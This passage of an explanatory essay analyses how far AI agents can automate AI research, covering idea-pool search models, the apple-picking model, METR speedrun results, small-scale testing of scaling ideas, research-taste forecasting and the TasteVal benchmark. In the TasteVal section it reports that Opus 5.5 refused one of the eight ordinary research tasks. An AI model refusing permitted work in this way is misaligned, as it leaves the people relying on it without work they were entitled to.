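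A researcher with weaker judgement needs a much larger pool of ideas to pick one that is equally good. Suppose that each idea has a true value and an apparent value, that both are normally distributed, and that the correlation between them is ρ. An idea that looks one standard deviation above the mean then has an expected true value ρ standard deviations above the mean. The best-looking of ten ideas appears, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a researcher whose judgement has a correlation of 0.6 with the truth can expect a true value of 0.6 × 1.54, or about 0.92. With a correlation of 0.3, the expected value is only 0.46, and the researcher would have to choose from nearly 600 ideas to reach 0.92. The disadvantage grows with the size of the pool. If the first researcher chose from 100 ideas, the second would need about 2 million to match the result.

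A few accurate tests can replace this kind of judgement. Someone with no judgement who tests four ideas at random and keeps the best can expect a result 1.03 standard deviations above the average idea, slightly more than the better judge gets by choosing among ten without a test. Good screening is still valuable when each test takes a lot of resources, or when there are far too many ideas to test, as with Jones's recipes.

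Better ideas on average can make up for running fewer experiments, but this is harder when the tail is heavier. Under a normal distribution, going from 100 to 10,000 experiments adds 1.34 standard deviations to the best result, so a researcher whose ideas are better by that amount on average can do as well with 100 experiments as others do with 10,000. Under a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2, the researcher's ideas would have to be ten times as valuable.

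Over a longer period, however, growth may depend on the pool improving. *Innovation as a search process*, a short note on Kortum's model, shows that growth dies away if the number of researchers stays constant and the pool never changes. With an exponent of 2, one discovery in 100 improves on the best technique once that technique is ten times the smallest value, and only one in 10,000 does once it is a hundred times the smallest value. If researchers instead learn from each advance, so that the worst technique they discover is always half as good as the current best, one discovery in four is an improvement, however far the field has come. Some learning of this kind does occur. *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) found that later failed grant applications scored better than first ones, which independent draws from a fixed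 pool would not explain.

A wider range of ideas can help even if it lowers their average quality. Suppose the quality of a conventional researcher's ideas has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while an eccentric researcher's has a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. With one experiment, the conventional researcher does better on average. With four, the eccentric researcher's best result is very slightly better on average. With 100, the best result averages 3.3 for the eccentric researcher and 2.5 for the conventional one, and with 10,000 it averages 5.3 and 3.9. When many ideas can be tested accurately, a researcher who proposes strange ideas, most of them bad, is therefore more useful than one who proposes consistently decent ones.

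### Pools with an upper limit

Researchers benefit from extra experiments in a heavy-tailed field only if they would eventually propose the very valuable ideas. The candidate pool, the set of ideas a given researcher or AI system would ever propose for testing, may not contain any of these.

If the values of ideas follow a Pareto law with an exponent of 2, one idea in a hundred is worth more than ten times the smallest value. With the full pool, the median best result is 12 times the smallest value after 100 draws and 120 times after 10,000. Without the top hundredth, it is 7.7 times after 100 draws and 10 times after 10,000. Running a hundred times as many experiments then improves the result by about 30% instead of tenfold, and no number of experiments can raise it above 10 times the smallest value. Early results would barely reveal that the top ideas were missing, because 100 draws from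 the full pool also contain none of them about 37% of the time.

A pool of ideas can also run out because ideas repeat. If a system has 500 distinct ideas and picks one at random for each test, it will have tried about 91 of them after 100 tests and 432 after 1,000. Another 9,000 tests will add only the remaining 68. Progress also stops there if gains stack, because the same improvement can't be added to a model twice.

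In METR's experiments with AI agents on the speedrun, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of the training program. Most were different settings of the same few quantities, and the final improvement was about 1%. The variants look more like repeated samples from a narrow pool of ideas than 650 separate ideas. A shortage of ideas also limits people, though at a higher level. One of the contributors METR interviewed said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." However, experiments in this contest use little compute, so compute could matter much more in research on large models.

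### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty (2026) include a limit of this kind in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, in which a person and a robot pick apples from the same tree. The robot costs less to run and picks faster, but it can only reach the lower branches. The apples represent possible improvements to an algorithm, and the robot represents an AI agent, a system that carries out research on its own. An apple counts as low if the agent can find it, however hard it might be for a person to find.

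Let λ be the share of apples within the agent's reach. People find apples anywhere on the tree at rate r_H and agents find low ones at rate r_A. If a lab spends x_H on people and x_A on agents, the share of apples left is

λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H).

The first term covers the low apples, which both people and agents can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can reach. Suppose agents can reach 30% of the apples and work ten times as fast per dollar as people (r_H = 1 and r_A = 10).

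| Spending | Share found by people alone | Share found by agents alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 19% |
| 0.34 | 29% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 30% |
| 1 | 63% | 30% |

Agents start faster, but people overtake them at a budget of about 0.34. If agents worked a hundred times as fast as people, they would reach 30% sooner but still stop there, because only a wider candidate pool raises the ceiling.

The cheapest plan is to spend on agents first and switch to people when an extra dollar brings the same return from either. In this example, the switch happens at a budget of about 0.135, when agents have found 22% of the apples. From then on, each dollar spent on people removes the same fraction of the remaining apples as it would have without the agents. A new generation of agents therefore brings a jump in progress rather than a permanently faster rate. Cunningham and Shetty still expect overall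 progress to look fairly smooth, because new models arrive often and researchers also use AI to help with their own work.

In this model, agents can beat the best human result without being able to replace people. Suppose agents working alone can reach only 30% of the apples, and people have already picked half of all the apples, evenly across the tree. Agents can then add up to another 15% and set a new record. A second run of the same agents would find almost nothing, while a second team of people would keep making progress. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that agents in March 2026 could improve well-studied algorithms by the equivalent of about a week of professional work. Elsewhere in the same essay, they estimate around a month, based on what they call a very loose reading of the evidence.

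In Kortum's model, draws come from a fixed distribution, so the best result so far determines the chance of future improvement. In the apple-picking model, that chance also depends on whether people or agents made the earlier improvements. If people have picked 30% of a tree's apples, agents can still find another 21% of the original apples, but if agents picked that 30%, they can find no more. Cunningham and Shetty see this as a simplified version of search over a hilly landscape, and conjecture that agents are good at climbing small nearby hills but worse at finding distant ones.

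An apple's height represents its difficulty for the agent, and the model has no separate term for value. If the most valuable improvements are also the hardest, agents may capture little of the value even if they can find most improvements. For example, agents that could find 80% of all improvements would capture only 20% of the value if the other improvements held the remaining 80%. If the most valuable improvements were spread evenly among the easy and hard ones, agents would capture 80% of the value. A heavy tail would therefore favour agents or people depending on how difficult the most valuable improvements are for agents, which the model does not specify.

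Cunningham and Shetty also describe a version in which agents improve their successors. Each apple that agents or people pick, beyond some minimum number, raises the next generation's reach by β. With no further human effort, improvement sustains itself only if β times the density of apples just above the agents' current reach exceeds 1. Suppose β is 2 and reach rises by 0.01. At a density of 0.6, the agents find 0.006 more apples, which raise the next generation's reach by 0.012, and the process grows. At a density of 0.4, the next increase is only 0.008, and the increases keep shrinking, adding up to 0.05 in total. Cunningham and Shetty call this a proof of concept. They have no measurement of the density, and the model leaves out the cost of experiments and the possibility that a human discovery creates new work for agents.

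METR used the speedrun to examine the pattern of fast early gains followed by a plateau. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 each for model use and experiments, starting from a record set in March 2026. It estimated the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement, assuming that people need $2,500 for each 1%. This budget, which METR calls the expenditure horizon, ranged from zero to about $3,300, and people were the better value above it. The two best models finished with improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. The starting program already contained some improvements made by AI systems, so it may have had fewer easy improvements left than a program that only people had worked on.

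METR describes the agents' curves as typically L-shaped, as the apple-picking model implies. But the newer models' gains kept rising roughly with the logarithm of spending, into the thousands of dollars. Draws from an exponential distribution with no upper limit would give the same pattern, and people with steady returns would still overtake the agents. The runs are too short to tell the two explanations apart. If the agents' pool has a ceiling, larger budgets would eventually stop helping, whereas with an exponential tail, raising the budget from $10,000 to $100,000 would add about as much as the increase from $1,000 to $10,000 did.

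## Whether cheap experiments can reveal ideas that pay off at scale

The search models above assume that testing an idea reveals its value. But a small training run shows only how well the idea works in a small model, and the most valuable innovations in language models gave their largest gains at large scale. An automated researcher with enough compute for thousands of small runs but few large ones has to judge ideas at small scale, where the best may look ordinary or even worse than the methods they would replace.

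### Two curves that cross

The reducible loss is the part of the loss above the floor that no model can go below. Suppose that it follows these curves for an existing method and a new idea, where C is training compute in FLOP and the units of loss are arbitrary:

existing method: 10 × (C/10^15)^(−0.05)

new idea: 11 × (C/10^15)^(−0.06)

The gains in the last column are for the new idea trained with the compute in the first.

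| Training compute (FLOP) | Existing method | New idea | Ratio of losses | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 1.10 | 0.15 |
| 10^17 | 7.94 | 8.34 | 1.05 | 0.37 |
| 10^19 | 6.31 | 6.33 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 10^21 | 5.01 | 4.80 | 0.96 | 2.4 |
| 10^23 | 3.98 | 3.64 | 0.91 | 5.9 |

The curves cross where (C/10^15)^0.01 equals 1.1, at about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP. At 10^15 FLOP, the existing method matches the new idea with about a seventh of the compute, so a researcher who tested only at that scale would sensibly drop the idea. At 10^23 FLOP, however, the existing method would need six times the compute to match it.

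Running both methods at 10^15 and 10^17 FLOP could show that the gap is closing. But the ratio of their reducible losses changes by less than 5% between those scales, so detecting the change depends on how much results vary from run to run. If the random variation in reducible loss has a standard deviation of 1%, one run of each method at each scale puts the change slightly more than two standard errors from zero. If the standard deviation is 3%, the same confidence requires nine runs of each method at each scale, or 36 in all. Those 36 runs would use about 0.0018% of the compute of one run at 10^23 FLOP, so an automated researcher could easily carry them out.

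However, repeating experiments doesn't remove systematic errors. If the new idea's settings suit it at 10^15 FLOP but put it at a 5% disadvantage at 10^17, the gap will not appear to close at all. Small errors in the slope also cause large errors in the forecast. If the researcher estimates the difference between the exponents as 0.01 ± 0.0025, the crossing could lie anywhere from 2 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP, and the gain at 10^23 could be anywhere from 2.4 to 15. A direct test at 10^21 FLOP would avoid most of this uncertainty, but it takes as much compute as 10,000 runs at 10^17.

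### Which past ideas looked good in small models

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) divide innovations into compute-independent advances, which help about equally at any scale, and compute-dependent advances, which help little or even make results worse at small scale but help a great deal at large scale. From published results, they estimate gains of 20 to 50 for the Transformer, 7 to 11 for mixture of experts and 4.8 to 7 for sparse attention, in which each token draws on only some of the earlier ones. They class all three as compute-dependent. Their compute-independent examples have smaller gains, such as 1.7 for rotary position encoding.

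They then trained versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each. For each change to the model, they compared how many steps it took to reach a given loss with and without it.

| Change | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
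| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The last three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sparse attention and multi-query attention hurt the smaller model but barely hurt the larger one, as expected of advances that depend on compute. But two sizes so close together can't establish a trend, and a full-size model of this kind needs about 600,000 training steps to converge. FlashAttention doesn't change the result of the calculation, so its gain of 1.06 is probably noise. The figures for sparse attention in the larger model also conflict. Its reported gain is below 1, but its loss of 3.42 is better than the unmodified model's 3.54, which by the paper's definition should give a gain of at least 1.

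The gains from the supposedly compute-independent changes shrank with scale. Together they were equivalent to 3.48 times the compute in the smaller model but only 1.80 times in the larger one. Small runs can therefore lead researchers to overestimate some ideas as well as underestimate others.

An experiment can also miss a useful idea if it measures only training loss. Multi-query attention reduces the memory a model needs while it generates text. In the original 2019 tests, it made generating each token about twelve times faster, but training took about as long as before and predictions became slightly worse, so the training loss alone would have given no reason to keep it.

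Henry Josephson, one of the team, drew a stronger conclusion in a guest essay for Epoch AI, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025). He says that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate, and that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the total gain, though he gives no calculation for that figure. If the gains estimated in the team's paper multiply together, compute-dependent advances account for 86% to 89% of the total on a log scale, about the same as Gundlach and colleagues' figure for scale-dependent innovations.

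A researcher with very little compute could have seen that the Transformer was an improvement, though not that its gain would eventually exceed a thousandfold. The lowest estimate of the gain, 20-fold, comes from a translation model that took only 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP to train. In the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted for language modelling, the LSTM's reducible loss is 20% above the Transformer's at 10^16 FLOP and 27% above it at 10^17. Extended downwards, the curves cross only near 10^13 FLOP. Josephson's essay defines a compute-independent advance as one whose benefits appear at small scale and "continue or accelerate" as scale increases. By that definition, the Transformer would be compute-independent in these experiments. This may vary between tasks, since Sanderson and colleagues cite a 2021 study of acoustic models in which LSTMs were more efficient at small scale.

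### How much compute the original experiments used

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations used in pre-training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models of 2024. For each innovation, it adds up the compute used for all the experiments in the paper that introduced it.

| Innovation | Year | Compute for the original experiments (FLOP) |
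|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10^19 |
| RMSNorm | 2019 | 1.4 × 10^20 |
| SwiGLU | 2020 | 5.6 × 10^20 |
| Rotary position encoding | 2021 | 9.6 × 10^19 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | 1.05 × 10^23 |
| DeepSeek's mixture of experts | 2024 | 1.2 × 10^23 |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | 3.9 × 10^23 |

Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible number of operations. Most of these are faster ways to do mathematically equivalent calculations, so a short speed test is enough, although some of the tests needed hundreds of modern chips. Among the other 27, the Transformer needed the fourth-smallest amount of compute. A single H100, a standard AI chip, could repeat all the experiments in the Transformer paper in about 11 hours at its full rated speed. The Chinchilla study, near the other end of the list, used about 2,600 times as much compute. These two innovations dominate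 Gundlach and colleagues' account, and the Transformer is the larger of the two.

Barnett estimates that about half of the innovations would have been possible with only the compute used to train GPT-2, or with only eight H100s. Excluding nine innovations that used negligible compute, the compute used per innovation grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). If this continues, the median will reach about 10^24 FLOP in 2028. But researchers may have used more compute just because they had it, even if newer ideas didn't need it.

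These figures omit failed experiments and most of the later work that confirmed the innovations at larger scale. They measure the resources needed to first show that an idea works, and establishing that it will work in a frontier model could take far more.

### Ideas that fail on the way up

Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped to pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". In a February 2025 interview quoted by Sanderson and colleagues, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, said that researchers test many ideas at small scale, try the successful ones at medium scale, and then test those that still work in larger experiments. Dean hoped that automation could make this process 100 times faster.

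Many ideas that pass small tests will probably fail at large scale, even if the tests are fairly accurate. Suppose that 10 ideas out of 1,000 would help at large scale, and that a small test correctly classifies 80% of both the good and the bad ideas. Then 8 good ideas and 198 bad ones would pass, so 96% of the ideas that pass would fail at large scale. Two more rounds of testing with the same accuracy and independent errors would leave about 5 good ideas and 8 bad ones.

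Paino's remark concerns bad ideas that pass a small test, and the next round can expose those. A laboratory learns much less about good ideas that fail, because nobody tests them again, so it can't judge from experience how many it has lost. The assumption of independent errors also doesn't hold for an idea like the one in the example, which would fail every test below 10^19 FLOP for the same reason. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that such algorithms exist, but nobody knows how common they are.

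### Reading the trend from small runs

An experimenter can check whether an idea makes performance improve faster as models grow, rather than judging it by a single result. Gundlach and colleagues found this difference in scaling between the LSTM and the Transformer using models of at most 29 million parameters. Their final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips, which were introduced in 2017. They first ran short trials at 11 model sizes with eight learning rates each, or 88 trials per design, to find how the best learning rate changes with size. An automated system could do the same for many ideas.

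Gundlach and colleagues, however, already knew which two designs were worth comparing, and they had Transformer settings that the field had taken years to work out. The difference between the exponents, 0.026, was also 2.6 times as large as in the example above. Kaplan and colleagues, without that hindsight, fitted trends across many model sizes and still recommended the wrong balance between model size and amount of training text.

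König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, argue that small runs alone can never establish that a result will hold at large scale, so researchers have to check with larger runs. They find that small runs have a mixed record of predicting large ones. In one case, developers accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs that used a thousandth of the compute. But several studies found that scaling laws for model and dataset size hold only while the mixture of training data stays the same.

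Predicting how well one method will do is also easier than predicting which of two will do better. In the example, the new idea's reducible loss at 10^23 FLOP is 8.5% lower than the existing method's. A 10% forecasting error might be acceptable when planning a training run, but it could easily put the two methods in the wrong order.

### Choosing between alternatives

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested how well small training runs predict which of two datasets will produce the better large model. They trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 datasets, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. Ranking the datasets using models with 150 million parameters identified the better dataset at 1 billion parameters in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing.

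DataDecide also tested eight ways of fitting a trend across several model sizes, and none made better decisions for the same compute than ranking the data recipes at one size. This is evidence against relying on slopes, at least when choosing training data. Noise may be one reason, since the standard deviation between runs that differed only in their random seed reached 2 percentage points on most tasks for some recipes, even at the largest size. The result also covers a much smaller jump in scale than the step to a frontier model. The largest models used 6 × 10^20 FLOP each, about 44 times as much as those with 150 million parameters, because the amount of training text grew with the size of the model.

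The choice of measurement can matter as much as the size of the model. On a multiple-choice test, a small model might raise the probability of the correct answer from 1% to 5% and still get the question wrong, so its accuracy would not show the improvement. Using probability-based measurements, Magnusson and colleagues could predict more than 80% of the comparisons on several benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge and programming, with 0.01% of the compute of the largest models. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) searches for the measurement on a small model that correlates best with a large model's score on reasoning tasks, even if the two measurements are different.

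Some apparent failures of small runs come from how researchers compare alternatives. They often train every data recipe with the same settings to make the comparison fair. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) points out that different recipes work best with different settings, which developers would normally tune before a full-scale run. It proposes a different protocol for small runs and reports that, in experiments on 23 recipes, the resulting rankings agree much better with those of tuned large models.

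New algorithms probably face a similar disadvantage, because researchers have usually spent years tuning the method they are trying to beat. An automated researcher could tune each idea before rejecting it, but each test would then take dozens of runs instead of one. Tuning matters less in larger experiments if an idea's advantage grows with scale. Forethought imagines a world where nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026. In that world, a badly built Transformer might be only 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, instead of 1,000 times, but its advantage would still be obvious.

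### Ideas that need a strong model first

For some ideas, a series of small runs may show no trend. Reinforcement learning for reasoning, for example, works only with a model that already solves some problems. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^64. This is about 0.06% when p is 0.001%, 6% when p is 0.1%, and 96% when p is 5%. Experiments with models for which p is below about 0.1% would mostly produce no successes to learn from, and an experimenter who fitted a curve to the results would conclude that the method doesn't work.

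König and colleagues point out that small models can't be used to study a behaviour that appears only above a certain size. Epoch AI thinks reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time with a model like GPT-2. Forethought also expects the benefit of reasoning training to depend on scale, partly because small models stop improving at a much lower level, but finds no conclusive evidence.

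One way around the problem is to give a small model easier tasks, so that it sometimes succeeds, although a gain on easy arithmetic may be weak evidence of a gain on difficult proofs. A laboratory that already has a strong model can also try many training methods on it without paying for pre-training again. These experiments may be cheap for the laboratory, but researchers without access to the model may be unable to run them.

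Testing an idea at scale is a separate problem from thinking of it. Epoch AI notes that the ideas behind reasoning training and learning from human feedback could have come from work on small models, and to some extent did. Large models were essential only to find out whether the ideas worked. An automated researcher might instead have enough compute to test an idea but no reason to propose it. If it also chose its next proposals based on what had succeeded in small runs, it would gradually concentrate on ideas that work in small models.

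Theory can sometimes give researchers a reason to propose an idea and to keep it after a poor first test. Ordinary attention compares every token with every earlier one, so the work grows as n² for a text of n tokens. Sparse attention reduces this to n√n. A researcher can calculate the saving without training anything: it is a factor of roughly √n, or 32 for 1,024 tokens and 256 for 65,536. Finding out how much worse the model's predictions will become still takes an experiment.

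## Research taste in people and in AI systems

An automated researcher with plenty of compute still has to decide which ideas to propose, which of them to test, and whether to stop after a disappointing first result. Research taste is skill in making these decisions. Some forecasters of AI progress treat it as a multiplier on experiments, so that a lab with twice the taste learns as much as one that runs twice as many experiments. Until recently, forecasters chose the size of the multiplier by judgement.

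### Problems, experiments, results and paradigms

A researcher can be good at choosing problems but bad at choosing experiments or interpreting results. For example, someone trying to improve an LSTM in 2016 might have chosen to work on the model's weak memory for long passages instead of its training speed. They might then have compared two memory sizes with everything else held fixed, and had to decide whether a 1% difference was a real effect or noise.

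A researcher could also have done all three very well and ended up with a slightly better LSTM. The Transformer came from a different kind of choice, which was to stop processing text one step at a time. A new paradigm like this changes which problems and experiments are available.

Small improvements mostly require good experiments and careful reading of results, so an AI system with those two skills could keep finding them. Gundlach and colleagues, however, attribute 72% of the log gain up to 2023 to the Transformer, which would mean that the choice of paradigm mattered most.

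### How much better the best researchers are

Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) roughly estimates that top researchers at frontier AI companies earn more than ten times as much as most of their colleagues, and perhaps more than a hundred times as much as an average postdoc. They need not be a hundred times better at research, because small differences in ability can lead to large differences in pay when one person's work reaches a huge market and several slightly weaker people can't replace the best one.

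Epoch AI imagines a lab that can run only ten large experiments at a time. A superstar researcher gets insights from three of them, and a "merely very good" one from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they end up with the same two insights. The lab might therefore pay far more for someone who is only 1.5 times as good.

Forecasters have used ratios much closer to 1.5 than to 100. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the AI Futures Model, the successor to the model behind the AI 2027 scenario. AI 2027 had argued that automated research would soon hit sharply diminishing returns unless AI systems became better than people at selecting experiments. In the newer model, taste follows a lognormal distribution among human researchers. The median researcher has a taste of 1, and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 standard deviations above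 the median, has a taste of 3.7, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5.

The model puts AI systems on the same scale, where they gain a fixed number of standard deviations each time effective compute doubles, even after they pass the best person. One of the model's milestones is an AI researcher whose lead over the top human is twice the top human's lead over the median. If the top human is at the 99.9th percentile and leads are measured in standard deviations, this system would have a taste of 3.7^3, or about 50.

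The evidence for the shape of this curve is a survey with 12 responses. The model's builders used the answers to compare how much taste rises per standard deviation in two ranges, from the 90th percentile to the top and from the median to the top. The ratio was 1.01 if the top researcher is the best of 1,000 and 0.95 if the best of 100, so the rise seems about equally steep throughout the human range. One of the builders advised treating the survey with great skepticism. The survey also does not cover ability beyond the best human, and a critic of the model said he had no idea whether a researcher nine standard deviations above the median would really have ideas 50 times better. The builders replied that the model includes an upper limit on taste, which makes growth slower than exponential in practice.

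The critic also questioned the model's use of the average taste of everyone in the company. Under this approach, the top 0.3% of researchers supply only about 1% of the total, though in reality they may set the direction for everyone else. The builders had planned to try a different formula but ran out of time. They acknowledge that only some of the model's parameters are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

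These guesses matter because of a feedback loop. Let S be software efficiency, and suppose it improves according to

growth rate of S = (taste × experiments) / S^β,

where β says how much harder progress becomes as software improves. If the supply of experiments is fixed and taste grows as S^m, the growth rate is proportional to S^(m − β). Growth therefore speeds up if m is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. With β = 1 and m = 1.2, each doubling of efficiency makes further growth 15% faster. With m = 0.8, it makes growth 13% slower. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* calls the first case a "taste-only singularity", because better taste is enough to sustain it without better coding or more compute. One builder's settings gave it a probability of 38%.

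### Taste as a stock that wears out

The AI Futures Model ties research taste to general capability, but taste also depends on experience. Researchers develop it by seeing how experiments turn out, whether their own or ones they read about. Their taste becomes less useful as the field changes, because what works in one kind of model may not work in the next.

Suppose a team gains one unit of taste from every 100 experiments and loses 10% of its taste each year as the field changes. With 1,000 experiments a year, it gains 10 units a year, and its taste levels off at 100 units, where gains and losses balance. If automation doubles the number of experiments and the field doesn't move any faster, the team's taste rises to 200 units. But if the field also moves twice as fast and the team loses 20% a year, its taste stays at 100. The team would then have to learn more from each experiment to improve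 its taste.

Research taste goes out of date, which limits how much an AI system can gain from reading every textbook and paper. The reading adds a lot of knowledge at once, but that knowledge keeps losing value. Experiments also help keep taste current, so a lab that cuts back on them loses some of its ability to choose the next ones. How serious this is depends on how quickly taste goes out of date, which nobody has measured. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers probably made a lot of detailed knowledge about LSTMs useless, but the habit of checking for noise would have carried over.

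### A direct comparison with experts

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures two of the three skills: designing experiments and interpreting their results. Its eight tasks include selecting training data, pre-training language models and modelling human preferences. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that future models can't train on the answers, but they published one that they didn't use in the test. In it, the researcher selects 500 million tokens from about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages. A fixed script trains a small model on the selection, and the score is the model's average loss across the languages.

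The person or AI system under test describes each experiment in words and never writes code. A separate AI coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, runs the experiment and reports the results without offering advice. Another AI system checks each description and rejects any that would leave research decisions to the coding agent. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100 chip and 120 hours overall, running one experiment at a time.

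The 24 human experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field beforehand, and at least two attempted each task. The human baseline is demanding because it is the best attempt on each task, while each model's result is an average over six runs.

The main measure is similar to a compute-equivalent gain. If the best expert reaches some score after 40 hours and a model reaches it after 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2. The second measure is the final score, scaled so that a naive solution gets 0 and the best expert gets 1. The table gives both for six of the models, with 95% confidence intervals.

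| Model | Compute multiplier | Final score relative to best expert |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 (0.06–0.55) |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 (0.22–0.73) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 (0.39–0.98) |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |

Opus 5.5 was the best model and cost about $282 per run, compared with $9,123 for an expert. It refused one of the eight tasks, but excluding that task for everyone barely changes its result. The compute multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every 3 months since (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). Final scores have doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant acceleration.

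The separate coding agent doesn't seem to hurt the models' performance. Opus 4.8's multiplier was 0.80 when it did the whole job itself and 0.84 in the normal test.

### Why speed and final scores diverge

From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, the compute multiplier rose about ninefold while final scores roughly tripled. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the multiplier rose another eightfold, but final scores rose by only 63%. Later score improvements were therefore worth much more compute.

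Diminishing returns probably explain part of this. Suppose that the best expert's score rises by 0.1 each time the hours double, reaching 0.8 after 10 hours, 0.9 after 20 and 1.0 after 40. A model that needs 40 hours to reach 0.8 gets a multiplier of 10/40, or 0.25, and one that reaches 1.0 in that time gets a multiplier of 1. The second model's score is only 25% higher, but its multiplier is four times as large. A weak model with a score of 0.2 would have to double its score to 0.4 for the same fourfold rise. On a curve like this, steady percentage growth in final scores produces accelerating growth in the multiplier.

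The multiplier also misses some progress, because once a model passes the best score of whatever it is compared with, only the time it took to get there counts. Jaffe and Sherburn reduce this problem by comparing the newest models with Opus 5.0, which is closer to their level than the experts are, and converting the results to the human scale. A model still gets no credit for going beyond the best score of Opus 5.0. They also designed most tasks so that the best possible score is far above the experts' results, so a fixed ceiling is unlikely to explain the slower growth in final scores. That growth may also have sped up a little. The statistical test for a break in the trend gave December 2025 as the most likely date for both measures, but for final scores the evidence was too weak to rule out chance (p = 0.12).

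The multiplier is more useful to a lab that wants to repeat expert-level work with less compute. Final scores are a better measure of whether a model finds better solutions than people do, and by that measure the lead is about 14%. This is a real improvement, but it is small compared with what one might expect from a multiplier of 2.3 and a three-month doubling time.

Neither measure shows whether a solution contains a new idea. To find out, Jaffe and Sherburn had another AI model, Fable 5.0, search the literature and classify 540 final submissions from 18 models. "Tuned" submissions followed a known recipe, "composed" ones combined published parts in a new way, "modified" ones changed the structure of at least one part, and "invented" ones contained a structural part that didn't exist in the literature. None of the 540 submissions were invented, and neither were any of about 1,600 other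 experiments from the most successful runs. Most submissions from weaker runs were tuned, and most from stronger runs were composed. Modified submissions were rare until GPT-5.6 Sol.

The experts didn't invent anything either. Their submissions were 20% tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. But there were only about two dozen human runs, so experts could invent something in as many as 12% of runs and still have a one-in-twenty chance of inventing nothing in this sample. The same calculation for 540 independent model submissions gives an upper limit of about 0.6%. So the test shows that models rarely invent anything under these conditions, but it can't show whether people do so more often.

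The tasks leave little room for a new paradigm. In the published example, the rules fix the model, tokenizer and training script, so a researcher who thought of a better architecture couldn't use it. Limited compute alone doesn't explain the lack of inventions, since the experiments in the original Transformer paper could be run within 40 hours on one H100.

### Where the models are still weak

A system can have a high compute multiplier and still be weak at particular skills. In the runs that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1, which had a multiplier of 1.72, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, while people usually changed one thing at a time.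 Experts proposed about 49 experiments per attempt, and Opus 5.5 proposed about 24.

The models also remain fairly poor at predicting results. In a separate test, they forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments from each experiment's description and the earlier results in the same run. Repeating the last score gives an error of 0.61, and random variation between runs makes an error below about 0.21 impossible. The best models have closed roughly half of the gap between these two figures. The error has fallen by only about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo, and if the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap around October 2030. A researcher who could predict results well would save compute by skipping experiments with obvious outcomes.

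More thinking seems to help. When Opus 5.0 had to keep working between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished, its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38. The interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no improvement. Opus 5.0 also read more widely, wrote down predictions before experiments and set conditions for stopping them. The total cost rose by 53%.

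TasteVal also gives the researcher a clear goal. Scoring usually takes under ten minutes and has little noise, and the validation score predicts the final score well. In frontier research, people often have to work out what counts as progress. To imitate this, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of the tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Neither drop is statistically significant with so few tasks. The experts had been shown the scoring method, so the models might have compared better with experts who had not.

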